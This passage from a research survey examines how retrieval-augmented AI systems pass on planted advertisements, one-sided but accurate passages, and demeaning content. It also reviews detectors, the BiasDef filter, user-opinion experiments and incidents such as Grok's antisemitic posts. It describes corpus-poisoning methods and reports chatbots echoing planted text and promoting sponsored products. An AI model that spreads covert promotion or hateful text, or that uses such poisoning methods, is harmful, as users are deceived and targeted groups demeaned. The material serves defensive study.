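The other filter is a compressor, a language model that summarises the parts of the retrieved passages that help to answer the question. Although its prompt doesn't mention advertising, it removed soft ads well enough for Liang and colleagues to call it secure against them, presumably because a brand name doesn't help to answer a question about exchange rates. For at least one of the two filters they tested, their own results contradict the claim that these attacks easily bypass the filter.

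However, in the trials with repetitive or conflicting passages, the compressor removed details needed for the answers. An operator would have to decide how much detail to give up for protection against advertising.

### Three passages for two places

The four retrievers differed little in their vulnerability to soft ads: a word-matching system, an embedding model and two combinations of both kinds of search. The test was too easy for the attacker, so this result does not show that advertisements can get past every retriever.

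In the formal description of the dataset, the corpus for each question holds two clean sentences and one altered to include an advertisement. The retriever returns two of the three, so picking at random would return the advertisement two-thirds of the time. The corpus also leaves out the clean version of the altered sentence, so the retriever never ranks the two versions against each other.

The published code suggests a somewhat larger corpus. Liang and colleagues supply one clean file for the whole soft-ad task, and the software adds the attack texts to it. The documentation doesn't give the file's size, but if it pools two clean sentences for each of 100 questions, it has about 200 sentences. Pooling would make little difference, because most of the extra sentences would be about other news. A retriever that found the right subject would still be choosing two sentences out of about three.

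The generator results roughly indicate how often the advertisement was retrieved. By default, the software adds the advertisement to the corpus and uses the inference-based filter. If the comparison of generators used those settings and every model received the same passages, the advertisement must have reached the prompt in at least 73% of trials, because ChatGLM 6B repeated it that often. GPT-4 would have repeated it in 71% to 97% of the trials where it reached the prompt, and Baichuan 13B in 41% to 56%.

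Getting an altered news sentence retrieved would be much harder in a corpus with thousands of articles about exchange rates. A large corpus doesn't guarantee safety, since planted text in the ShieldRAG experiments often ranked first while making up only one passage in 2,000. But those attackers wrote their passages to be retrieved, while SafeRAG's annotators wrote theirs to read naturally, and the experiment can't show how well such sentences would rank in a large corpus.

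### From advertisements to sneers

Liang and colleagues treat the soft ad as an exception, since they concede that advanced generators already avoid ordinary implicit toxicity. If they are right, generators block most implicit toxicity, and the broad claim that it passes through the whole system is false. The claim might be true if they are wrong about generators, but their experiment still doesn't test it.

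They may well be wrong, because in one of the two papers they cite on this point, the 2023 study by Wen and colleagues, even a language model acting as judge missed most of GPT-3.5's implicitly toxic replies. A generator might still leave such text out, but that study gives little reason to think it would recognise the text as toxic.

Advertisements also have an advantage over sneers in getting past the generator. Safety training teaches a model not to insult groups of people, but a model has to be able to name companies. An answer about the exchange rate that says which company supplied a forecast follows good journalistic practice. SafeRAG's direct insertions can therefore succeed because the generator credits its sources properly. If the same sentence implied that foreign traders are dishonest, the generator could leave out the insinuation and still give the user everything they asked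 for.

A direct test would not be hard to build. The same annotators could work a demeaning aside into the same 100 sentences, and the researchers could run both versions through the same pipeline. People would have to judge the answers, because a paraphrased insinuation has no fixed keyword to search for. The result could be higher or lower than 60%.

### Is a hidden advertisement toxic?

There is a reasonable case for treating some hidden advertisements as seriously as toxic text, because readers believe the source is neutral and so have no reason to allow for a commercial motive. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with native advertising, which imitates editorial content in newspapers and magazines. Such advertising works better when readers don't realise what it is, and many jurisdictions require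 advertisers to disclose it.

SafeRAG's examples add false authority to the deception, and believing them could do a reader more harm than a rude word would. Someone who believes the government backs a health platform may follow its advice instead of seeing a doctor, and someone who mistakes a financial brand for a trusted source of forecasts may move savings to it.

However, a soft ad isn't rude or disrespectful, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of toxicity. Its harm also depends on the product. A hidden mention of a cheap and effective sleep tablet is dishonest but might leave the reader better off. If every text with a concealed interest counted as toxic, the term would cover many press releases and be of little use to anyone building a filter.

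It seems clearer to call these passages deceptive promotion and to assess the harm of each one. SafeRAG counts both a bogus government endorsement and a passing credit to a data provider as successes if the keywords appear, so its average of 60% measures how often the advertisements are repeated, not how often they harm readers.

### Planted by outsiders or sold by the operator

The attacker in SafeRAG is an outsider who inserts an advertisement into the corpus without the operator's knowledge. Operators also sell advertising. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

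A user might be unable to tell the advertisements an operator has sold from those outsiders have planted in an answer, but the two call for different remedies. The operator can label the advertisements it has sold, but not planted ones it hasn't noticed. It has a commercial reason to remove planted advertisements, which earn it nothing, and none to remove its own. Users who want protection from the operator's advertisements may therefore need a detector on their own devices, whereas the operator is better placed to look for planted ones.

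The advertisement also enters at a different point. *GEM-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, compares two methods. One puts the advertisement in the operator's instructions to the model, and the other adds it after the model has written an answer without it. On questions that simulate a search engine, answers from the first method scored 42.6 for accuracy on a scale of 0 to 90, compared with 59.6 for one version of the second. Telling a model to advertise while it answers seems to make the answer less accurate.

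Heineking and colleagues describe proposals that go further and let advertisers bid to change the probability of each token. The whole answer could then favour the advertiser, with no separate sentence to label or remove.

Users can resist some of this pressure from the operator. In a study by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative after a soft nudge from the operator. *Just Ask for a Table* builds on that study and tested four requests that a user can add to the question. The most effective request reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models.

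Such requests would probably help less against a planted advertisement. The operator's nudge is separate from the facts about the flights, so a model asked to lay out the facts can leave it out. But a false endorsement in a retrieved page is presented as one of those facts, so the model might include it even in a careful table.

### The Touché competition

A detector that reads finished answers could in principle catch both kinds of advertisement. In 2025 the Touché lab, which organises shared research tasks, ran a competition in which teams wrote answers with hidden advertisements in one task and built detectors for them in the other. The training dataset contained about 11,300 answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, some of which GPT-4 had rewritten to include an advertisement.

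That dataset was too easy to classify. In *TeamCMU at Touché*, Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025) report that a simple classifier was about 98% accurate on unseen answers from the dataset, but caught only about a third of the advertisements written by their own system, which used a wider range of marketing styles. The classifier had probably learned to recognize how GPT-4 inserts advertisements.

Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report a similar drop in *IU-NLP at Touché*. Their detector based on MPNet, a small language model, had an F1 score of 99 on the familiar dataset but 51.1 in the official test. Their other detector, based on DeBERTa, won the competition with 77.3.

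| Detector in the official test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues, DeBERTa | 78.8% | 75.8% | 77.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, DeBERTa with added training data | 94.5% | 47.9% | 63.6 |
| Organisers' baseline, MiniLM | 72.8% | 48.2% | 58.0 |
| Dutta and colleagues, MPNet | 97.7% | 34.6% | 51.1 |

*Selected from the 16 official results listed by Kim and colleagues.*

The best detector for a user depends on how common advertisements are. When they are rare, false alarms are the main problem, as with toxicity classifiers. In the competition version of the dataset, about 31% of test answers contained an advertisement. At that rate, the figures in the table imply that the winning detector wrongly flagged about 9% of clean answers and the one by Kim and colleagues about 1.2%. If only one answer in 20 contained an advertisement, about 31% of the winning detector's flags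 would be correct, compared with 67% for Kim and colleagues' detector.

Kim and colleagues trained their detector on more subtle advertisements and on neutral descriptions of real products, which raised its catch rate on their own system's ordinary output to about 90%. But when the system wrote several versions and used the one the detector rated least like an advertisement, the rate fell to about 49%, so an advertiser who can consult the detector has a large advantage.

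In the writing task, the organisers' hidden classifier caught 99.6% of the baseline's advertisements and 72.1% of those from the team that hid them best, so even the best-hidden advertisements were fairly easy for it to find. But in the other task, most of the competing detectors missed more than half of the advertisements.

### New styles and newer models

Heineking and colleagues tested what happens when advertisers change their style after the detector is released. They trained seven detectors on a larger dataset of 44,727 answers, about 14,000 of which contained advertisements. The answers came from four AI search services and mostly responded to commercial questions, such as how to find last-minute travel deals.

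They then had language models rewrite the 1,904 advertisements in the test set in four styles. An overt advertisement praises the product openly, while a covert one might mention it as one option among several. Either kind can appeal to emotion or give reasons, such as a low price. They also replaced the models that wrote the original advertisements with newer ones, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 4.

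To measure the effect, they compared the odds of finding an advertisement before and after each change. A detector based on MiniLM, for example, found 1,785 of the original advertisements and missed 119. It found 1,355 covert emotional ones by newer models and missed 549. The odds ratio is

OR = (1,355 / 549) / (1,785 / 119) ≈ 0.165

so the odds of catching an advertisement fell to about a sixth of what they had been. Covert advertisements that gave reasons were harder still for most detectors.

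| Detector | Original advertisements caught | Covert, reasoned advertisements by newer models caught |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels each token | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labels each token | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, judges pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, judges pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, judges pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest (word-based) | 91.4% | 43.0% |
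| Support-vector machine (averaged word vectors) | 81.2% | 50.8% |

*Recall reported by Heineking and colleagues.*

The two best detectors label each token as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, other advertising text or ordinary text. They use the whole answer as context, so they can connect a flattering adjective with a product named elsewhere. The random forest, one of the two detectors light enough to run easily on a phone, lost the most.

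The ModernBERT token detector also raised few false alarms. Its precision of 99.5% implies that it wrongly flagged about ten of the 4,316 clean answers. If one answer in 20 had an advertisement, about 96% of its flags would be correct. Many clean answers to shopping questions name products, so the detector must have learned to do more than look for brands.

The later study's results are much better than the competition's, and the training data probably explain much of the difference. MiniLM scored an F1 of 58.0 as the organisers' baseline but 95.7 on the original test set in the later study. Detection can evidently work well when the developer has examples similar to the advertisements in use.

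Detecting an advertisement is easier than removing it. On the hardest set, the ModernBERT detector marked the exact boundaries of only about 69% of the product names, advertiser names and other advertising phrases. An ad blocker that relied on this detector would sometimes leave part of the advertisement in place or remove part of the answer.

These detectors might also do worse on SafeRAG's soft ads. Heineking and colleagues added each advertisement to a finished answer, and each one promotes a product with a list of qualities. A soft ad that credits a financial brand with a forecast contains no such list and no praise. The training labels may also be flawed, because the clean answers came from live search services, which draw on web pages that outsiders may already have filled with promotion. If some of that promotion reached the answers, the detectors learned to classify it as clean.

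### What readers notice

Readers can't be relied on to catch covert advertising that the system misses. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, describes a study by Tang and colleagues. The 179 participants often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed advertising. Such advertising can still be harmful when readers prefer it, because they can't object to an influence they haven't recognised.

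People object to such advertising when asked. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people in which more than a third of the written responses about concerns mentioned trust and objectivity. One participant worried that trust in AI would stop people from noticing hidden advertisements. The sample is small, but the worry fits the behaviour that Tang and colleagues observed.

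Noticing a product is also different from recognising an advertisement. Hu and colleagues had language models judge whether a user would notice the product and how much the user would trust the answer. They report that human participants broadly agreed with these judgements. On the search-engine questions, when the advertisement was in the operator's instructions, answers scored 88 for notice and 23 for trust, on the same scale of 0 to 90. When the system instead added the advertisement to a finished answer and smoothed the wording, the product was almost as noticeable (85), but the answer was judged more trustworthy (37).

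## Passages that are true but one-sided

A passage can mislead by leaving things out, as well as by adding something false, as SafeRAG's soft ads do. If a user asks whether a country should tax carbon, the retriever might return five accurate, courteous articles about higher fuel bills and closed factories, and none about lower emissions or rebates to households. This is slanted selection, in which every sentence is true and polite but the retrieved set favours one side of a question or one group of people.

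*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) defines context bias as leaving out facts that a reasonable reader needs, "even if everything stated is technically true". *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) gives a German example, in which a conservative newspaper reported that only half of the people in a poll considered the public broadcaster ARD politically balanced, while 22% thought it leaned left. Both numbers may be right, but they leave about 28% of the respondents unaccounted for and suggest that the public agrees with a common conservative complaint. Such cherry-picking can mislead readers as badly as falsehood, but they tend to judge it much less harshly.

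### Why filters have nothing to detect

A toxicity classifier would give the five carbon tax articles low scores, and it would be right to, since they insult nobody.

An automated fact-checker splits a text into claims, looks for evidence on each and gives a verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues that context missing from a claim matters only if adding it would change the verdict. By that rule, a claim that a carbon tax raised petrol prices can leave out that the government returned the money to households, because the claim is true either way. Human fact-checkers can be stricter. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), which draws on PolitiFact's work, uses a truth scale with a "half true" rating for statements that omit important details.

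Even that rating applies to one statement at a time. Each of the five articles might describe its factory fairly, and only the set as a whole would then be slanted. A filter that scores passages separately gives an article the same score whether the other four support or contradict it.

### Measuring the slant of a passage

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, study attackers who plant factually correct passages that favour one side of an open question. To measure the effect, they devised a polarization score, which places passages about the same question on a line between the two sides.

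They begin with eight anchor passages, written by a language model, that take different positions on the question. An embedding model turns each anchor into a vector. Since all the anchors are about the same question, the largest differences between their vectors should reflect their positions. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the direction **u**, of length 1, along which the anchors vary most:

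**u** = arg max Var(**E** · **u**)

where **E** is the table of anchor vectors. The score of any passage d, with vector **E**(d), is then

PS(d) = **u** · **E**(d)

Suppose vectors had two entries instead of hundreds. Two anchors in favour of a carbon tax have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28), and two against it have (0.96, −0.28) and (0.8, −0.6). The second entry varies far more than the first, so **u** is (0, 1), and a passage at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) = −0.6.

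Now suppose that the five retrieved passages score 0.6, 0.28, 0, −0.28 and −0.6, for an average of 0. If planted passages scoring −0.6 replace the first three, the average falls to about −0.54. Wu and Saxena define epistemic bias as the average after the attack minus the average before it, and calculate it the same way for the system's answers. The choice of which side gets positive scores is arbitrary, and with real embeddings a score of 0 does not mean a passage is neutral.

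The score seems to capture stance well. GPT-5.2 rated 350 passages on 50 questions from strongly opposed to strongly supportive, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the score's, where 1 would mean the same order.

### Planting true passages

The main experiment used 452 contested questions and a corpus of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question, Wu and Saxena planted 1, 5 or 10 machine-written passages that leaned one way, then did the same with passages that leaned the other way. The system retrieved five passages per question. The generators were Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1.

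Without a defence, the planted passages displaced between 15% and 98% of the relevant pages the system would otherwise have retrieved, depending on how many were planted. The corpus held only about ten genuine pages per question, so ten planted passages matched them in number. Search results for a question with thousands of genuine pages would presumably be harder to dominate.

The answers shifted towards the view in the planted passages, and shifted further when there were more of them. All three generators shifted by similar amounts, so using a larger model did not reduce the effect. The shifts were smaller in two other datasets, whose questions left less room for opinion. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that, even without a retriever, showing a model arguments for only one view steered its response towards that view.

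Wu and Saxena report the shifts in units of their score, which do not show how many answers changed sides. Their prompt also told the generator to think critically and reach its own conclusion instead of listing the passages' arguments. An assistant whose operator wants it to present both sides of a contested question might shift less, but it would probably have to rely on its training to describe a side that no retrieved passage mentions.

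### What the fact-checker found

Wu and Saxena ran both planted and ordinary passages through WikiCheck, an automated tool that checks sentences against Wikipedia. It gave no verdict on about 70% of the sentences in either kind of passage. Of the sentences it could check, it found support for 73% in passages planted to push the score up, 79% in those planted to push it down, and 63% in ordinary passages. An operator who removed the passages with the most refuted sentences would therefore have removed more ordinary text than planted text.

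The result is weaker evidence that the planted passages were true. The ordinary passages in the main experiment are Wikipedia pages, yet a checker that relies on Wikipedia rejected 37% of their checkable sentences. Wu and Saxena attribute this partly to sentences that look false out of context and partly to the checker itself. A checker that appears to make so many errors could also miss false statements in the planted passages. A better checker might catch some of these, but it would still have no grounds to reject a passage that is accurate but leaves out relevant facts.

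### How BiasDef works

BiasDef, the defence Wu and Saxena propose, looks for a cluster of highly relevant retrieved passages with unusual polarization scores. An attack should produce such a cluster because planted passages need to be very similar to the question for the retriever to return them, and they need to favour the same side to shift the answer.

The filter orders the candidates by similarity to the question and tries cutting the list at different points. At each cutoff t, it compares the distribution of scores below the cut, L, with the distribution above it, R:

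KL(L ‖ R) = Σ L(y) log(L(y) / R(y))

where y runs over the possible scores. The result is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. The filter chooses the cutoff with the largest result, discards everything above it as planted, and passes on the five most relevant passages that remain.

With BiasDef, planted text filled 4% of the retrieved places when each question had one planted passage, 19% when it had five and 20% when it had ten. The filter removed all planted text for more than 70% of questions. Where it failed, it must often have let several planted passages through.

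BiasDef reduced the average shift in answers on the main dataset by a factor of 5.1 for Llama 3, 6.3 for the DeepSeek model and 8.6 for GPT-4.1. On the other two datasets, the factors were 4.9 and 2.5. These factors correspond to reductions of 60% to 88%. The shift was about four times as large under MMR and SMART, the two best-known older methods that reorder results for variety, as under BiasDef, because selecting for variety can bring in planted passages along with genuine ones.

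The filter always cuts the list of retrieved passages at some point and discards those most similar to the question, even when nobody has planted anything. Without an attack, this reduced the share of relevant pages retrieved from 64% to 56%.

Wu and Saxena prove that their cutoff is the best possible if every planted passage is more similar to the question than every genuine one. If the similarity scores of planted and genuine passages overlap, no cutoff can remove all the errors. Having too few candidates also causes errors that no cutoff can remove. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5) for n candidates, so going from 20 passages to 100 would only about halve it. The improvement was smallest on the dataset drawn from Reddit discussions, where the planted passages also fitted the assumptions worst. Only 44% to 50% of them were both highly relevant and clearly slanted.

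### Attackers who know about the filter

Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker can't easily adapt to BiasDef, because planted passages with a stronger slant shift answers further but are also easier to separate from the rest. They think avoiding this trade-off would require precise knowledge of the genuine passages, which their attacker doesn't have.

For a corpus drawn from Wikipedia or the open web, that assumption looks wrong, because anyone can read the genuine passages. It is more plausible for a private store, but outsiders would also find it harder to plant text there. The argument is theoretical, and Wu and Saxena did not test an attack designed to evade their filter. It would also help to measure the trade-off between how strong a slant is and how often it passes the filter, since a slant that is half as strong but always passes could do more damage than a strong one that the filter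 usually removes.

### Edited documents and readers' opinions

An attacker can also edit existing documents. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered documents on more than 80 controversial topics from the debate site ProCon.org, so that a retriever would return them for many questions on the same topic and the answers would lean one way. The edits had to keep most of the original wording and meaning, but the additions did not have to be true.

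A language model rated each answer as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). After the attack, ratings differed from those of the original answers by 0.49 on average. But ratings also varied by 0.24 from run to run without an attack, so the attack accounts for a change of about 0.25, an eighth of the scale. Filtering out odd language, hiding random words and reranking with a second retriever all failed to stop the attack.

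Results for this family of attacks vary a lot with the measure and the setup. *FlippedRAG* (2025), an earlier attack, reports an average 50% shift in opinion towards the attacker's side. *Confundo* (2026) compared both attacks with its own by the tone of the answers, and found that the other two produced negative answers to at most 10% of questions.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the answers affected readers. They divided 54 college students into two equal groups, one of which unknowingly used a poisoned system. Each student asked about two topics over three rounds and then rated their own position on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour).

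| Question | Direction of the attack | Ordinary system | Poisoned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | In favour | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Should humans colonise space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 |

*Average opinions reported by Gong and colleagues.*

Each difference is about one step on the seven-point scale. With 27 people in a group, chance differences between the groups could explain some of it. The students also gave their opinions straight after using the system, when the effect was probably strongest. A later experiment in *DiscourseFlip* (2026) found an effect in the same direction. Among participants who used a manipulated system, 51.85% moved towards the attacker's side, and the average shifts on the two topics were 22.57% and 23.72%.

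### Collections with a known slant

Controlled studies of bias use collections whose slant the researchers know in advance. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, gathered 64,142 sentences about gender, age, race and religion. They then asked 16 models questions that the accompanying text didn't answer, such as which of two colleagues who were late, a man and a woman, was the secretary. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones, so a model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0.

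When the collection held only stereotypes, the gender score rose from −0.45 to 12.21 for the instruction-tuned Qwen 72B model and from 2.12 to 9.67 for OpenAI's o4-mini. A collection of reversed stereotypes lowered the score for most models. The effect was much weaker when the question came with clear evidence about who did what. However, the documents were blunt sentences, such as a claim that women don't know how to drive, so the study measures how models respond to slant that a filter could recognise.

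Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, planted text that looked more respectable. Their attack, BRRA, raised the share of biased answers in all four models tested. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 33% to 80% on one set of gender questions, and Llama 3 8B's from 20% to 90% on questions about elderly people. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 15 and 20 questions. If so, the first increase was from 5 biased answers to 12.

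BRRA differs from slanted selection because its planted documents gained authority by citing fictitious studies, which a fact-checker could look up. The attacker could also change the stored vectors and put the planted documents first in the index, which someone who only publishes a web page cannot do. Wang and colleagues suggest a defence that adds random noise to the question's vector and fairness instructions to the prompt. When Wu and Saxena tried the noise against their own attack, the system still lost up to 98% of the relevant pages.

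In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying slanted selection without an attacker. One of their collections contains Wikipedia introductions to historical figures, about three-quarters of them men. They asked models, for example, to choose between Plato and Susanne Langer when naming a philosopher whose work had impact. Their other collection has equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements. Scores run from −1 (always the man, or the liberal statement) to 1 (always the woman, or the conservative statement).

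| Generator | Politics, no retrieval | Politics, five passages | Gender, no retrieval | Gender, five passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | −0.25 | −0.073 | −0.664 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | −0.42 | −0.255 | −0.482 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | −0.135 | −0.032 | −0.418 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.225 | −0.365 | 0 | −0.495 |

*Bias scores reported by Zhao and colleagues. Without retrieval, Gemma and Mistral refused most questions, which pulls their scores towards 0.*

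The balanced collection made the two most slanted models less slanted, and the male-dominated collection made every model favour men. With a single retrieved biography, Llama's gender score reached −0.8, meaning it chose the man 90% of the time, up from about 54% without retrieval. The prompt made the models pick one of two names based on the context, so they had less freedom than an assistant writing a paragraph.

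Zhao and colleagues found that a simple sum predicts the slant of the answers fairly well:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L

Here Eₚ is the average slant of the passages in position p, wₚ is the model's sensitivity to that position, and L is the model's own slant. Suppose a model has sensitivities of 0.4 to the first position and 0.2 to the second, and a slant of −0.1. Two passages that score 1 give 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5. One passage from each side, scoring 1 and then −1, gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Retrieving equal numbers from both sides therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. The formula worked less well for some models on gender, particularly Gemma with five passages.

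Retrieval from ordinary text can reduce bias. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, gave Llama 3 8B passages from Wikipedia or a general crawl of the web, and its overall bias score on three tests of stereotyping fell from 2.72 to about 2.3. Most of those passages probably had little to do with the stereotypes. When the model had to reason step by step, its score with retrieval rose to between 3.4 and 3.5. A slanted search doesn't always change the conclusion. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) slanted the searches of a fact-checking system, which then retrieved different documents, but a claim the paper traced through every version of the system received similar verdicts.

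### Is there a neutral baseline?

One objection is that whether a text seems biased depends on the reader's views. Someone who opposes a carbon tax might regard five articles about closed factories as an overdue correction. Wu and Saxena give an example of an answer, produced before any attack, to the question of whether to impose stricter carbon regulations. It states that there is a scientific consensus that they are necessary and that modelling suggests a net gain in jobs. A critic could fairly call that answer one-sided, since climate science doesn't settle how to weigh costs against benefits.

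Generators also have leanings. *MillStone* (2025) measured the positions of nine models before giving them any arguments. Asked whether the US penny should stay in circulation, seven models answered overwhelmingly in favour of withdrawing it, while Llama 3.1 8B answered in favour of keeping it in every trial. Switching models can therefore change a system's default position even if the corpus stays the same.

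Wu and Saxena reply that they don't need to know what is neutral, because their measure compares the system before and after somebody adds passages. The threat is that an outsider secretly changes which views the system retrieves. This seems right as an account of tampering, since people who disagree about carbon taxes can still agree that a lobbyist shouldn't be able to choose the system's answer.

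The reply works less well for a corpus that was already slanted before any attack. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the five passages score −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.28 and −0.28, for an average of −0.47. Since nobody has attacked the system, its epistemic bias is 0 by definition. If an editor then adds two accurate articles from the neglected side, scoring 0.6 and 0.28, and they displace two of the passages at −0.6, the average rises to about −0.06. The formula gives this correction a large bias, 0.42, even though it made the retrieved passages more balanced.

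The formula doesn't include the conditions Wu and Saxena could use to exempt the editor, who is neither covert nor unauthorised, and software that reads only the passages can't check them. BiasDef might discard the editor's articles if they were highly relevant and leaned differently from the rest. The collection of biographies is a real example of the same problem. It greatly increased how often the models chose men, but a measure of tampering would not capture this because no outsider slanted the collection.

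*Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), which studies a similar attack, measures distance from a fixed point instead. It scores an answer as 1 if it is in favour, −1 if it is against and 0 if it is neutral, and a defence succeeds if it moves the average closer to 0. This can detect a slant that was there from the start, but it assumes that the middle is the right position. In another example from Wu and Saxena, planted passages change an answer from saying that the HPV vaccine has an established safety record to saying that it has raised concerns among some experts. This moves the answer closer to the middle but makes it worse. *Factual Yet One-Sided* covers only questions on which evidence supports several positions, which should exclude vaccine safety, but somebody still has to decide which questions qualify.

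*DIVERGE* (2026), which aims to give more varied answers, warns against treating all viewpoints as equally reliable, especially on health, finance and law. Zhao and colleagues say that equal frequencies are a target for their test questions, not a general standard of fairness. An operator probably needs two kinds of measure, one to detect sudden changes in what the system retrieves and one to compare the corpus with a standard that people have argued for openly.

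### An ethnic group and a carbon tax

Suppose a user asks what a town with a large ethnic minority is like. The retriever returns five accurate, politely worded reports of burglaries by members of that minority, and none mentions that the minority commits burglary at the same rate as everyone else. The generator then describes the community mainly in terms of crime. The articles about the carbon tax also mislead by omission, and the polarization score would treat the two cases alike, even though only the burglary reports seem toxic.

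One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the conclusion that the selection leads a reader to draw would be toxic if a passage stated it openly. The burglary reports suggest that everyone in the group is a thief, which is demeaning, so they fit the definition of implicit toxicity. The carbon tax articles suggest that the tax costs more than it is worth, which is an ordinary political opinion. These articles may still do harm, as a one-sided page about a vaccine could, but "misleading" describes that harm better than "toxic".

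The subject of a passage doesn't determine whether it is toxic. An article on carbon taxes would be toxic if every tax evader it mentioned belonged to the same minority. A criminologist asking about burglary in the town might need the same five reports, along with the missing rate. The biographies are harder to classify. A reader might conclude from them that few women have done important philosophy, which some people would find demeaning and others would take as a fact about who could get an education.

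The experiments don't measure how often passages like the burglary reports would get through. Wu and Saxena planted supposedly accurate text, but they measured whether answers moved between two sides of a question, not whether they demeaned anyone. Wang and colleagues did target groups of people, but with invented evidence. A filter that checks passages one at a time would probably miss accurate burglary reports, just as it misses accurate articles about a tax. Safety training may, however, make the generator more likely to add context about a minority than about a tax. In the search-agent tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 did add such context when asked about crime by refugees, but in that case there was a false figure to correct.

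## Reported cases in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used systems the researchers had built themselves. Journalists, campaigners and academics have also found public chatbots and search engines passing on harmful text from the web. To confirm such a case, an investigator must know the user's question, the retrieved text and the answer, and show that the retrieved page caused the answer. The last step is the hardest because outsiders usually can't inspect what a commercial system retrieved. The evidence is strongest when the company confirms the source, or when the answer repeats something a tester had just invented.

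### Grok and "MechaHitler"

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok 4 could answer "MechaHitler" when a user asked for its surname. According to xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself by that name.

The question was innocent, and anyone can recognise the offensive part of the answer from one word. Deployed systems therefore don't always catch explicitly toxic text, even when a crude list of banned words would. Users noticed the offensive text at once, so the case doesn't meet the condition that the harm goes unnoticed.

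xAI responded by changing Grok's standing instructions. They now told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. This protects one topic and leaves the handling of other retrieved text as it was.

The meme came from posts that Grok itself had written on X, Musk's social network, on 8 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the version of Grok that replies to X users had produced antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and said that an update, live for 16 hours, had restored outdated instructions. These told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people, which led it to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. xAI published the new instructions and said it had removed the old code.

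The posts of 8 July are weaker evidence about retrieval than the surname case. Grok was replying to a thread, so it had the thread's text without searching for it. xAI says it ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible, but these don't show how Grok would have behaved in a civil thread with the same instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another likely cause, an instruction added days earlier not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which suggests that some users were provoking it deliberately.

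Together, the two incidents show how a system can add to the corpus it retrieves from. Grok's offensive posts became a meme, and about a week later xAI explained why Grok had retrieved the meme and treated it as a fact about itself.

### National IQ figures

The clearest case of implicitly demeaning content dates from October 2024. People of Color in Tech (2024) reports that Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the British anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, searched Google for the average IQ in different countries. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, gave figures from the work of the psychologist Richard Lynn. The magazine Wired confirmed the finding and found that Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity also referred to Lynn's work.

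Lynn's figures rest on dubious samples and methods, and white supremacists use them to argue for a racial hierarchy. A table of national IQ averages leads readers to conclude that some peoples are less intelligent than others, but it contains no offensive words, so a toxicity classifier would have had little to detect. A check on the source's credibility might have failed too, because the figures come from academic research. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* describes a list of 174 studies that used Lynn's dataset.

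Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* quotes Google's response that AI Overviews are meant to link to high-quality content but that some queries have little of it. This plausibly explains the retrieval failure. If most pages that give an IQ for every country copy Lynn's figures, a retriever that ranks by relevance will return those figures. Google's response doesn't explain why the generator presented them without a warning.

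The case has the same two limits as the bias cases in Dong and colleagues' search-agent tests. A fact-checker could have objected to the figures, and they were requested directly in the question. The case doesn't show how the same systems handle a demeaning aside in a page retrieved for another purpose.

### Summaries that follow the slant of the search

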